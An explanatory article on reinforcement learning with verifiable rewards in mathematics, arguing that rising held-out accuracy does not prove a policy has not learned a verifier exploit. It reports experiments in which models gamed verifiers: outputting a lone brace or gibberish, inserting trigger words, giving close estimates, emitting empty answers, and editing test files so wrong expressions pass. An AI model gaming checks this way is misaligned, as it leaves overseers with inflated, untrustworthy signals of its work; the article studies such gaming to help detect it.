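# Why rising held-out accuracy in mathematics training does not rule out verifier exploits

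## How mathematics training is scored, and what two rising curves are taken to show

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a machine can check. The model answers a problem, a program or a second model compares the answer with a known solution, and the result is the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Most open reasoning models now depend on RLVR.

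An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its reward from a neural network that imitates human preferences. A model can learn to produce answers that the network scores highly but people would not want, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes RLVR as an attempt to prevent this by replacing the network with a function that rewards only verifiably correct answers. Mathematics is the standard case because many problems have one short final answer, and a program can compare two short answers with little computation.

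Researchers usually track mathematics training by plotting two curves, the reward on training problems and the accuracy on held-out problems. When both rise, people often conclude that the model is learning mathematics and not exploiting the verifier. The strength of that evidence depends on how the scoring works.

### One problem through the loop

Take the problem "How many even numbers are there from 1 to 20,000?", which the training set stores with the reference answer 10000. The policy, meaning the model in training seen as a source of sampled answers, writes several complete solutions. Each one is a rollout. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, drew 16 rollouts for each question and put 32 questions into each training step. Four rollouts are enough here:

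- The first counts correctly and ends with 10,000 in a box.
- The second counts zero as well and boxes 10,001.
- The third halves 20,000 twice and boxes 5,000.
- The fourth reaches the length limit before it gets to an answer.

The verifier now gives each rollout its reward. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes the verifier as a program that extracts a piece of the text, normalises it and compares it with the reference. To extract the answer, the program looks for the box or other marker the instructions asked for, so the fourth rollout, which has no box, gets 0. Normalisation removes differences that carry no mathematical meaning, such as the comma in 10,000. The comparison can be a plain match of characters, a numerical test with some tolerance, or a symbolic test that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. With a plain match, the four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The working above the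 box does not affect them, so a lucky correct guess would get the same reward as a careful derivation.

The training method then turns rewards into changes in the model. The usual choice is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It scores each rollout against the others for the same problem, and the resulting number is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

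In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Every token (a word or a fragment of one) shares its rollout's advantage, so the update makes the tokens of the correct rollout more probable in their context and those of the other three less probable. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) points out that when all the rollouts for a problem earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem gives the update no signal.

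GRPO also uses clipping to limit how far one update can move a token's probability. Many versions add a penalty that keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the starting model.

### Whatever the verifier accepts

The advantage is computed only from rewards. If the verifier allows a numerical difference of one part in ten thousand, as one of the four checkers Xin audited does, it accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. The same four rollouts then produce a different update.

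| Final answer | Reward, exact match | Advantage, exact match | Reward, with tolerance | Advantage, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 10,001 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| none | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

The miscount now has the same advantage as the correct count. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training generally maximises the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, averaged over problems and rollouts. This probability is the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about GRPO, which they say "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts".

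A verifier can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive, or accepted error). *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects "3 hours" because its reference answer is "180 minutes". False negatives withhold reward that the policy deserved, which can slow or distort learning. But only accepted errors reward the policy for being wrong, so they matter most for the question of gaming. Correctness here refers only to the final answer. Gupta and Joshi note that if the reward were meant to track valid reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps would also count as a false positive.

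Scoring can also fail outside the comparison step. The reference answer may be wrong, in which case the policy is rewarded for reproducing the mistake. Extraction may pick up the wrong piece of text. In some set-ups the policy can alter the checker or its environment, though this is mainly a concern where the model runs code.

The type of verifier also matters. Rule-based verifiers apply hand-written tests of equivalence, and DeepSeek-AI chose them for R1's mathematics training because it had found neural reward models prone to hacking. Model-based verifiers use a language model to judge whether the answer matches the reference, which helps with unusual notation. Huang and colleagues also built a hybrid that applies the rules first and uses the model to check only the answers the rules reject. When they err, rule-based checkers of final answers usually reject correct answers, while generative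 models usually accept wrong ones, though there are exceptions to both patterns.

An exploit is a way of answering that produces accepted errors and that training has made more frequent. A single accepted error doesn't qualify, because the policy may miscount once, get its reward, and never repeat the mistake. With the tolerant checker above, an exploit might be a habit of estimating large numbers where the problem asks for an exact count. Huang and colleagues observed a much cruder exploit when they trained a policy against a verifier model they had fine-tuned for the job. The policy came to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. Repeated reward is enough to produce an exploit, whether or not the model intends it.

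Whether accepted errors can grow into an exploit depends on their pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. Random errors affect correct or incorrect answers by chance, whatever their content. Systematic errors follow from some property of the problem and the answer, such as closeness to the reference or the presence of a certain word. A policy can't learn to trigger random errors, but it can learn to produce a property that triggers systematic ones, such as a lone brace, if that property appears in its own rollouts often enough for training to reinforce it.

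### The tests outside the training set

Reward on the training problems shows only how the verifier scored the model's answers, so researchers also test the model on problems it does not train on. Papers on mathematics training repeatedly draw these test problems from three sources.

MATH is a collection of problems at five levels of difficulty. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a common split of 12,000 problems for training and 500 for testing. MATH-500 is a 500-problem test set of this kind. AMC and AIME are American school competitions, and AIME is the harder of the two. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives 40 problems for AMC 2023 and 30 for AIME 2024. The size of the AMC set varies, and *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) uses a version with 83 problems. AIME 2025 also has 30 problems, according to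 the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025). Researchers keep adding new years as they appear, and *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports results on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams.

Because the test sets differ in size, solving one more problem adds 0.2 percentage points on MATH-500, 2.5 on the 40-problem AMC set and 3.3 on AIME. A model's answers vary between attempts, so careful evaluations sample each problem many times and average the results. DeepSeek-AI took 64 samples per problem on AIME and 16 on MATH. The average estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

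The grader is the program or model that marks the test answers, and it may or may not be the same as the verifier. Xin notes that the checkers that supply training rewards also produce the accuracy figures on benchmarks. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), however, uses a different checker for each. In training, the verifier requires the text between a pair of answer tags to match the reference answer exactly, while the evaluation uses Math-Verify, an open-source library that parses mathematical notation. In either case, the plotted curve is held-out accuracy, the share of test answers that the grader marks correct. Nobody can directly observe true accuracy, the share that are in fact correct, without a perfect judge.

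### The inference and its premises

The best-known example of a rising held-out curve is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek-AI trained by reinforcement learning alone. During training, its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its accuracy on the hardest level of MATH rose from about 55% to about 90%. DeepSeek-AI took these results to show that the right incentives alone had improved the model's reasoning.

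The same report also gives an example of failure. When DeepSeek-AI trained with a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. Together with the AIME curve, this suggests a simple diagnostic, in which reward and performance rising together means learning, while rising reward with falling performance means hacking. *AutoRule* (2025), which studies training on human preferences and not on mathematics, uses a similar method, tracking performance through training and treating a decline as the sign of hacking. In formal work, Moya and colleagues draw on an earlier definition and call rising reward with falling correctness the signature of reward hacking.

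A second belief, that there is little to hack in mathematics, makes the diagnostic look safer there than elsewhere. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies faulty verifiers in another domain but assumes that in mathematics and code "the verifier is exact". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts the absence of reward-model error as the main advantage of RLVR. It acknowledges that an incorrect solution may pass, and gives weak test cases for code as its example.

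The full inference seldom appears in one place. It is that because reward and accuracy on held-out problems both rose, the policy has not learned an exploit. This is plausible for obvious exploits. If a policy answered every problem with a lone brace, any competent grader would mark the answers wrong, and held-out accuracy would drop. To cover less obvious cases, the inference needs five premises.

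1. Real gains and exploits exclude each other. If the policy is getting better at mathematics, then it is not also getting better at producing accepted errors.
2. The held-out test would reveal an exploit. The test problems would give the exploit occasion to appear, the grader would reject it, and the loss would be large enough to see in the score.
3. The reward's information about correctness caused the rise. With rewards that carried no such information, the same training would not have produced the same gain.
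4. The test problems are new to the model. Neither they nor their solutions appeared in the text it learned from before this training began.
5. The starting score was a fair measurement. The first point on the accuracy curve reflects what the model could already solve, so the height of the climb is the amount it learned.

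## How correct answers and accepted errors can increase together

Simple accounting shows that real gains and exploits need not exclude each other. Moya and colleagues sort a policy's possible answers into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so the probability of acceptance, p, has two parts:

p = p_G + p_H

Here p_G is the probability of a correct answer, which is the policy's true accuracy, and p_H is the probability of an accepted error. The average reward equals p. The hacked share, q, is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong:

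q = p_H / p

p_G and p_H can increase together, because both can gain probability from the rejected answers. The following hypothetical training run illustrates this.

| | Start | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, p_G | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Accepted errors, p_H | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Rejected answers | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Acceptance, p | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Hacked share, q | 5% | 20% | 41% |

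Between the start and the middle stage, acceptance rises by 33 points, 20 from correct answers and 13 from accepted errors. The policy has become better at solving the problems and much better at getting wrong answers accepted. The hacked share rises because accepted errors have grown by a factor of 7.5 and correct answers by a factor of only 1.5. From the middle to the late stage, acceptance rises by another 10 points while true accuracy falls by 10.

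The hacked share can also fall even as accepted errors become more common. If p_H had risen only from 0.02 to 0.025 while p_G rose from 0.40 to 0.60, the hacked share would have fallen from about 5% to 4%.

### When true accuracy still rises

Correct answers are the part of the accepted answers that is not hacked, so p_G = p(1 − q). Differentiating this product gives the condition for true accuracy to rise:

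change in p_G = (1 − q) × change in p − p × change in q

Here each "change" is a rate of change over time. The first term is the gain in correct answers that training would produce if the share of accepted answers that are correct stayed the same. The second is the loss from a fall in that share. True accuracy rises as long as the gain exceeds the loss.

In the invented run, the average values of p and q over each stage split the change in true accuracy exactly into a gain and a loss. From start to middle, the gain is 28.9 points and the loss is 8.9, so true accuracy rises by 20 points. From middle to late, the gain is 6.9 points and the loss is 16.9, so true accuracy falls by 10. The reward rises in both stages, so it does not show when true accuracy starts to fall.

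### What makes the hacked share grow

The accounting allows the hacked share to grow but does not explain why it would. To find the causes, Moya and colleagues analyse a simplified form of training in which the verifier and the distribution of problems stay fixed and the verifier accepts every correct answer. The policy follows gradient flow, meaning that its parameters move continuously, without sampling noise, in the direction that raises average acceptance fastest. Average acceptance is the reward, and it never falls, so any fall in true accuracy happens while the reward is rising.

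The analysis tracks the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers. The logarithm of this ratio rises and falls with q, and its rate of change is:

p(1 − p) × [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

G, H and N stand for correct, hacked and rejected answers. Each s is the gradient of its group's log-probability, so it points in the direction in parameter space that increases the group's probability fastest. The factor p(1 − p) is positive and affects only the speed, so whether the hacked share grows depends on the sign of the sum in the square brackets.

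The second term in the brackets is the hack bias. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. The hack bias is never negative, and it is zero when there are no accepted errors or when the parameter changes that favour accepted errors are the same as those that favour correct answers. If the gradients stay the same, a larger share of accepted errors strengthens the hack bias, which favours further growth in that share.

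The first term is the correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. Suppose the problem is to count even numbers, and the verifier accepts close estimates. If most rejected rollouts hit the length limit before reaching an answer, training will favour shorter solutions. Estimating is shorter than counting exactly, so favouring shorter solutions helps estimates more than correct answers, and leakage is positive. If most rejected rollouts were bad estimates, training would move the policy away from estimating. Leakage would then be negative and work against the hack bias.

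A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so an update from correct answers can also make accepted errors more likely, even when they are still rare. Suppose instead that a policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer, and that there is only one problem, with one answer of each kind. The formula then reduces to (1 − p)(p_H − p_G), so the hacked share grows only if accepted errors are already more likely than correct answers. Such a policy could not raise its hacked share from 5% to 20%, as the invented run does.

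The pattern of the verifier's mistakes matters too. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO with random errors, where every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted. They find that wrong answers die out if the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and the noise then affects only how long this takes. If the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate, they take over. In their experiments on Python programming, with artificial noise added to the reward, the outcome also changed where the two rates were equal.

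Random verifier errors cannot produce the pattern in the invented run. At the start, 60% of all answers are wrong and 2% are wrong but accepted, a false-positive rate of about 3%. If that rate had stayed fixed while true accuracy rose to 60%, accepted errors would have fallen to 1.3% of all answers and the hacked share to about 2%. Instead, the false-positive rate climbs to 38% by the middle and 70% by the late stage, because the policy has moved towards the particular wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Even at 70%, the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, yet true accuracy has fallen. An average error rate can therefore look safe while an exploit is growing.

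Egashira and colleagues propose a measure, conditional advantage, that helps predict what happens when a verifier accepts answers because they contain a trigger, such as a particular phrase. It is the average advantage that answers with the trigger would receive from a perfect verifier, so it is positive when those answers are correct more often than the rest. In their arithmetic experiments, training amplified even rare triggers with positive conditional advantage, because the policy learned them along with correct behaviour. True accuracy then rose, but not to the level that an exact verifier produced. Rare triggers with negative conditional advantage faded. These results suggest that an exploit can spread because it tends to appear in correct answers.

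Accepted errors do not always increase during training, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on code with the natural gaps in existing test suites, whereas earlier experiments had often added errors artificially. Accepted errors did not become more frequent in any of the three families it tested, and in one they tended to decline. In line with the theory of random errors, the paper explains that the tests accepted too much but still separated right from wrong on average. The result shows that finding accepted errors at the start of training is not enough to predict an exploit, but it doesn't settle how often exploits grow in mathematics, because programs and test suites differ from short mathematical answers.

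### Simulations and a small language model

Moya and colleagues tested their analysis in a simulation with eight problems and 48 possible answers to each, of which 16 were correct, 16 were accepted errors and 16 were rejected. All the answers shared the policy's four parameters. In the main comparison, the acceptance rate started at two thirds and only the initial hacked share varied.

| Initial hacked share | Initial true accuracy | True accuracy during training |
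|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | rose throughout |
| 0.3 | 47% | rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | 33% | fell throughout |

Acceptance rose in all three runs, and the formula accounts for the differences between them. Leakage began at −1 in each run, while the hack bias began at 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0, so the hacked share shrank at first in the run that started from 0.1 and grew in the other two. Early in the run from 0.3, acceptance, true accuracy and the hacked share all increased. Someone who stopped training then would have seen a real improvement in accuracy along with a growing exploit. Replacing the four-parameter policy with a small neural network gave the same three patterns.

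A further comparison kept the initial acceptance and the initial hacked share of 0.3 fixed and changed only the rejected answers, which altered the leakage. True accuracy rose briefly and then began to fall when leakage was +1, but rose throughout when it was −3. The answers that the verifier rejects can therefore make a large difference to how a run ends.

In the language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, to produce a twelve-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose first ten contained at least one mistake, so a model that copied the hint produced an accepted error. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints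 and answers that the verifier would reject.

Over 20 rounds of GRPO, acceptance on test problems rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The hacked share of accepted answers rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. All five repetitions showed the same trends, and a second fine-tuning mixture ended with 98.8% acceptance and 0.5% correctness.

This experiment shows that ordinary GRPO updates, with sampled answers and finite steps, can train a policy to produce almost nothing but accepted errors. It is weaker evidence about mathematics training because the researchers had taught the model the exploit in advance, and more than half of its accepted answers were already wrong when reinforcement learning began. Correctness also collapsed in this experiment, and only the simulations show correct answers and accepted errors increasing together.

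### How far the assumptions hold

The assumption about false negatives is the least realistic for mathematics, since rule-based checkers of final answers usually err by rejecting correct ones. With false negatives, true accuracy also includes correct answers that earn no reward. Reward can then rise while true accuracy stays the same, because the policy starts to write its correct answers in a form that the verifier accepts. The formula for the hacked share still holds among the accepted answers.

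Gradient flow is an idealisation too. Actual training takes finite steps based on a limited sample of rollouts, and it often adds clipping or a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the simulation, finite steps changed the results by only about 0.01 at the largest step size tested, but those steps still used exact gradients. The growth condition also applies only to the current policy, because the gradients change as the policy changes, so a hacked share that is rising now may later stop rising.

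In practice, researchers may repair the verifier during training or change the order and difficulty of the problems. These changes can shift both p_G and p_H even if the policy stays the same. Even without such changes, average accuracy can rise while the policy gets worse on some problems, because both probabilities are averages over problems.

### Why a joint rise can escape the definition of reward hacking

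In the first formal definition of reward hacking, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward with the true reward it stands for. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is the average reward a policy earns. Moving from π to π′ raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward. In mathematics training, the proxy reward is acceptance by the verifier and the true reward is true accuracy.

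The invented run doesn't meet this condition between the start and middle stages, because true accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.60. It meets the condition only between the middle and late stages. Moya and colleagues also distinguish a growing hacked share from reward hacking in this formal sense. A policy can therefore learn an exploit before reward hacking occurs under the formal definition.

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when a proxy is safe to optimise, so they naturally defined the danger as a possible fall in true reward. Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if moving from one policy to another would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward for at least one pair of policies. They point out that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. The definition was not meant as a test to show that a particular training run is free of hacking.

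Other definitions set different conditions for reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires that the proxy correlate with the true reward under a starting policy, and that optimising the proxy lead to a lower true reward than that policy achieved. Even the late stage of the invented run is not reward hacking by this definition, because its true accuracy of 0.50 is still above the initial 0.40. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as the discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. That definition can cover the middle stage, since it doesn't require true performance to fall.

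*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats a rising proxy with falling task performance as one sign of over-optimisation. It notes that an exploit may also be present from the start or leave quality unchanged. Wahi suggests also reporting the gap between the proxy and the true reward, which equals p_H when the verifier has no false negatives. In the invented run, this gap grows from 0.02 to 0.15 by the middle, revealing the exploit while true accuracy is still rising.

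An exploit can also hold accuracy back even as it rises. Suppose the same training with an exact verifier would have reached a true accuracy of 0.70 by the middle stage. The faulty verifier would then have left the policy 10 points lower, even though accuracy rose by 20 points. A comparison with the starting model alone would miss that loss. In another domain, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measures a faulty verifier's damage against a control run with exact rewards.

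### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Measuring p_H requires knowing which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, the training record alone is not enough to determine this, even if it includes every prompt, rollout and reward, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. The only judgement of correctness in the record is the verifier's.

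The proof compares two possible worlds with the same problems, verifier, starting model and random choices. Every answer that the verifier accepts is correct in one world, but some accepted answers are wrong in the other. The first training step therefore produces the same rollouts in both, and the verifier gives them the same rewards. The training method then makes the same update, so the next step begins from the same policy. The same argument applies to each later step, so the two records stay identical throughout training.

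A monitor that uses only the record must therefore give the same result in both worlds. It either raises a false alarm in the world without accepted errors or misses the errors in the other. Recording more steps or more internal quantities does not help, because those are also the same in both worlds.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not reveal which ones. Moya and colleagues show this by swapping the labels, so that every accepted answer that was correct in one world is wrong in the other. Both worlds again produce the same record, so any guess about whether a particular answer is correct is right in only one of them. For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on the record can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. This includes the common penalty for moving away from the starting model, which can limit how much p_H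 changes but cannot control whether it rises or falls.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues made an earlier form of this argument in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In one of their examples, a household robot receives the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot cannot tell from the rewards alone whether the reward for standing in the shower or for baking cakes is false. They call their result unsurprising, since it allows any relation between observed and true reward, and they take it as a reason to state which relations are plausible.

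The same qualification applies to mathematics, where correctness is not an arbitrary label. There are 10,000 even numbers from 1 to 20,000, so anyone who checks a rollout that ends in 10,001 can see that the verifier was wrong to accept it. The proof allows for this kind of detection, because the person checking uses knowledge of arithmetic that the rewards do not contain. A monitor with such knowledge may work well on a particular task. The proof shows that the verifier's feedback cannot guarantee detection by itself, however smoothly the reward rises.

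Moya and colleagues also tested how much a few outside labels could help. They repeated the digit-replacement training with audits that revealed whether some of the accepted answers were correct. From the audited errors, they estimated which parameter changes would make accepted errors more likely and moved the policy the opposite way. They adjusted this correction so that, to a first approximation, it would not reduce acceptance. When they audited each accepted answer with a probability of one quarter, runs used 72 audits on average and reached 95.2% test correctness, compared with 2.2% without audits. Accepted errors fell to 4.4% of all answers.

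## Training runs in which exploits and real ability both grew

In simulation, correct answers and wrong answers that the verifier accepts can increase together. To look for the same pattern in a language model, researchers need a way to check correctness that is not used in training. Some use a stronger model as a reference grader, while others choose tasks whose true answers a program can calculate. Only some of these experiments use mathematics, and their outcomes range from steady improvement to complete collapse.

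### Accuracy that rose before an exploit took over

The fullest evidence from ordinary mathematics problems comes from *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes the experiments that produced the lone-brace exploit. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about seven billion parameters, on DeepScaleR, a collection of problems with short answers. One run used only the rules in Math-Verify as its verifier, while the others used hybrid verifiers that added a language model as a second judge. One hybrid used the released version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Another used the same model after Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned it to judge answers.

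Fine-tuning improved the judge's performance on a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected. It recognised 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. A developer choosing a verifier by this test would have preferred the fine-tuned judge.

To check the rewards during training, the researchers sampled 1,000 training problems at each saved checkpoint, generated answers and had GPT-4o mark them. GPT-4o had agreed closely with two human annotators on a separate sample of 200 answers. For about 450 iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned judge stayed near GPT-4o's marks. Then the reward rose sharply above them, benchmark accuracy fell, and the run eventually collapsed. The rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's marks in the runs with rules alone and with the original judge. In a further run with xVerify-3B, a judge that gives a verdict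 without written reasoning, the gap between the reward and GPT-4o's marks never exceeded 0.004.

The best checkpoint of each run gives a different impression. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Verifier used in training | Rule-based grader | GPT-4o as grader |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.8 | 42.6 |
| Rules only | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| Rules and original judge | 58.3 | 60.4 |
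| Rules and fine-tuned judge (hacked) | 58.1 | 59.9 |

The hacked run gained more than 17 points under either grader and beat the run that used only rules. The exploit cannot explain that gain, because GPT-4o graded the answers independently of the judge used in training. The table therefore shows that one run can contain both a large real improvement and an exploit. It doesn't show that both grew in the same steps, because each figure comes from the best checkpoint, before the decline, and the reward matched GPT-4o's marks until about iteration 450.

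Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Skywork-OR1, another set of mathematics problems. The fine-tuned judge's reward diverged from GPT-4o's reference marks at about step 400. The run still raised the benchmark average from 41.0 to 55.5 at its best, a gain of 14.5 points, while training with rules alone reached 58.7. The exploit was easier to detect on a broader set of questions that included physics and finance. There, the reward diverged from the reference marks after about 200 steps, and the hacked run's best score on a science benchmark was 35.9, slightly below its starting score of 36.4.

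In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that exploitation grew while scores on an outside benchmark were still improving. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions in ways that met a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria each answer met, and those decisions determined the reward. Three stronger models judged the same answers for evaluation only.

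Every 25 iterations, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit and calculated the fraction, weighted by importance, that all three reference models rejected. This fraction rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The medical policy's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, rose until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Up to step 200, the reward and the HealthBench score were both rising, although a growing part of each new gain in reward was false.

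The 65% counts only recently gained credits and leaves out those the policy already had, so it is not the share of all credits that were hacked. The reference models can also be wrong, although requiring all three to reject a criterion makes the estimate cautious. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the fraction was much lower, staying between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

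### Accuracy that rose and then stalled

Egashira and colleagues directly observed growth in both exploits and real ability on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program could calculate every correct answer. They trained two models with a verifier that was exact except for one planted fault, then tested each model on 500 new problems from the same generator. The table below gives pass@1 scores in percent. It includes both temperatures tested because the starting scores depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

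| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, temperature 1 | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Starting model, temperature 0.6 | 53.3 | 28.3 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With the tolerant verifier, the policy quickly learned to produce close estimates, and by about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost every rollout then earned the same reward, so most advantages were zero. Accuracy stalled, but it had already risen well above the starting score at either temperature. If the verifier accepted nearly everything at the end of training, about three in ten of the Qwen model's accepted answers were wrong.

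A perfect grader marked those test answers, so the rise in accuracy was real. It occurred even though the policy used the exploit almost every time it failed to find the correct answer. Only comparison with the run that used an exact verifier showed that the fault had reduced the gain by 16 points for Qwen and 39 for OLMo.

Egashira and colleagues also tried alternating the faulty verifier with an exact one. For the faults that had caused a plateau, using the exact verifier on even one step in ten brought accuracy much closer to the level reached with the exact verifier alone. In most cases, the policy still exploited the fault on the remaining steps. It learned to combine correct reasoning with whatever triggered the faulty verifier, so accuracy and exploitation both ended high.

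A logic task produced a similar stall without a planted fault. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied problems in which a model must infer a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The verifier checked only whether the output labelled each train correctly, so a model could pass by listing the trains and their labels without finding a rule. Gupta and Joshi report that the verifier's reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250 of training. The gap reached 3.5 out of 10 by step 500, while the true reward stalled.

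Helff and colleagues also found the shortcut in released models trained by RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, but not in models without such training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Because these models differ in many other ways, the comparison links the shortcut to the reward less strongly than the training run does.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), by Khalifa and colleagues, puts an arithmetic game inside a coding task. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It can write to both the solution file and the test file, so it can make a wrong expression pass by changing the test. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, in two of eight cases trained by reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to hack and its true reward stalled. Hacking peaked at 80–90% of rollouts. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) later used the same environment and found that models trained with ordinary RLVR quickly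 learned the exploit.

*Countdown-Code* uses this wrapper because it assumes that ordinary mathematics has no loophole, since matching the answer and being correct "nearly coincide". That is fair for a strict comparison with a sound reference answer, but not for the hybrid verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested, where the loophole was in the judge and the policy needed no file access to exploit it.

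### Accuracy that collapsed

In the arithmetic experiments, a policy rewarded for the word "Certainly" mostly put it in front of sound working, but a policy rewarded for "python" wrote imitation code followed by an invented output. This code, which could not run, replaced the working that had produced correct answers, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

Collapse can also follow from faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi trained on MATH problems with a language model as judge, and five of ten runs collapsed. Most of the false positives were empty outputs, which the policy settled on within about 170 steps. In *Countdown-Code*, training also collapsed in two of six cases where the model had first been fine-tuned on data containing some hacks. Tracking held-out accuracy would reveal exploits of this kind, which is much of the reason people trust it. It would have missed the exploits that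 involved the tolerant arithmetic verifier and the word "Certainly".

### Inflated reward without a growing exploit

The main counterexample comes from training on code. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. In one set of runs, the model earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it earned reward by passing about 105 additional tests per task. The two sets were otherwise the same.

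The runs with the original tests received 8.37 points more training reward than the runs with the additional tests. On held-out tasks, scored with the additional tests for both sets, they finished only 0.20 points behind (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Both sets improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks. The weak original tests therefore inflated the reward but did little measurable harm to ability.

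Some of the inflation came from mistakes in the stricter tests, which rejected correct programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned reward but failed the stricter tests, and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Wrong programs sometimes received all the positive advantage in a group. In about 12% of groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the stricter tests.

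Even so, the share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests did not grow over 400 steps. Runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no growth either, although one of those comparisons could have missed a modest rise.

### Reaching the trigger often enough

These outcomes differ partly because a fault affects training only if the policy finds it. The "python" exploit destroyed the arithmetic ability of two base models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced the word during training, so its accuracy followed roughly the same course as with an exact verifier.

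Egashira and colleagues also planted a fault that made the verifier accept any answer whose length fell within a chosen range. This fault was harder for the policy to exploit than one based on a word. In most settings, the verifier accepted fewer than 30% of wrong answers throughout training. Wider ranges were easier to hit, as were ranges around 300 tokens, close to the length the policy reached under exact training.

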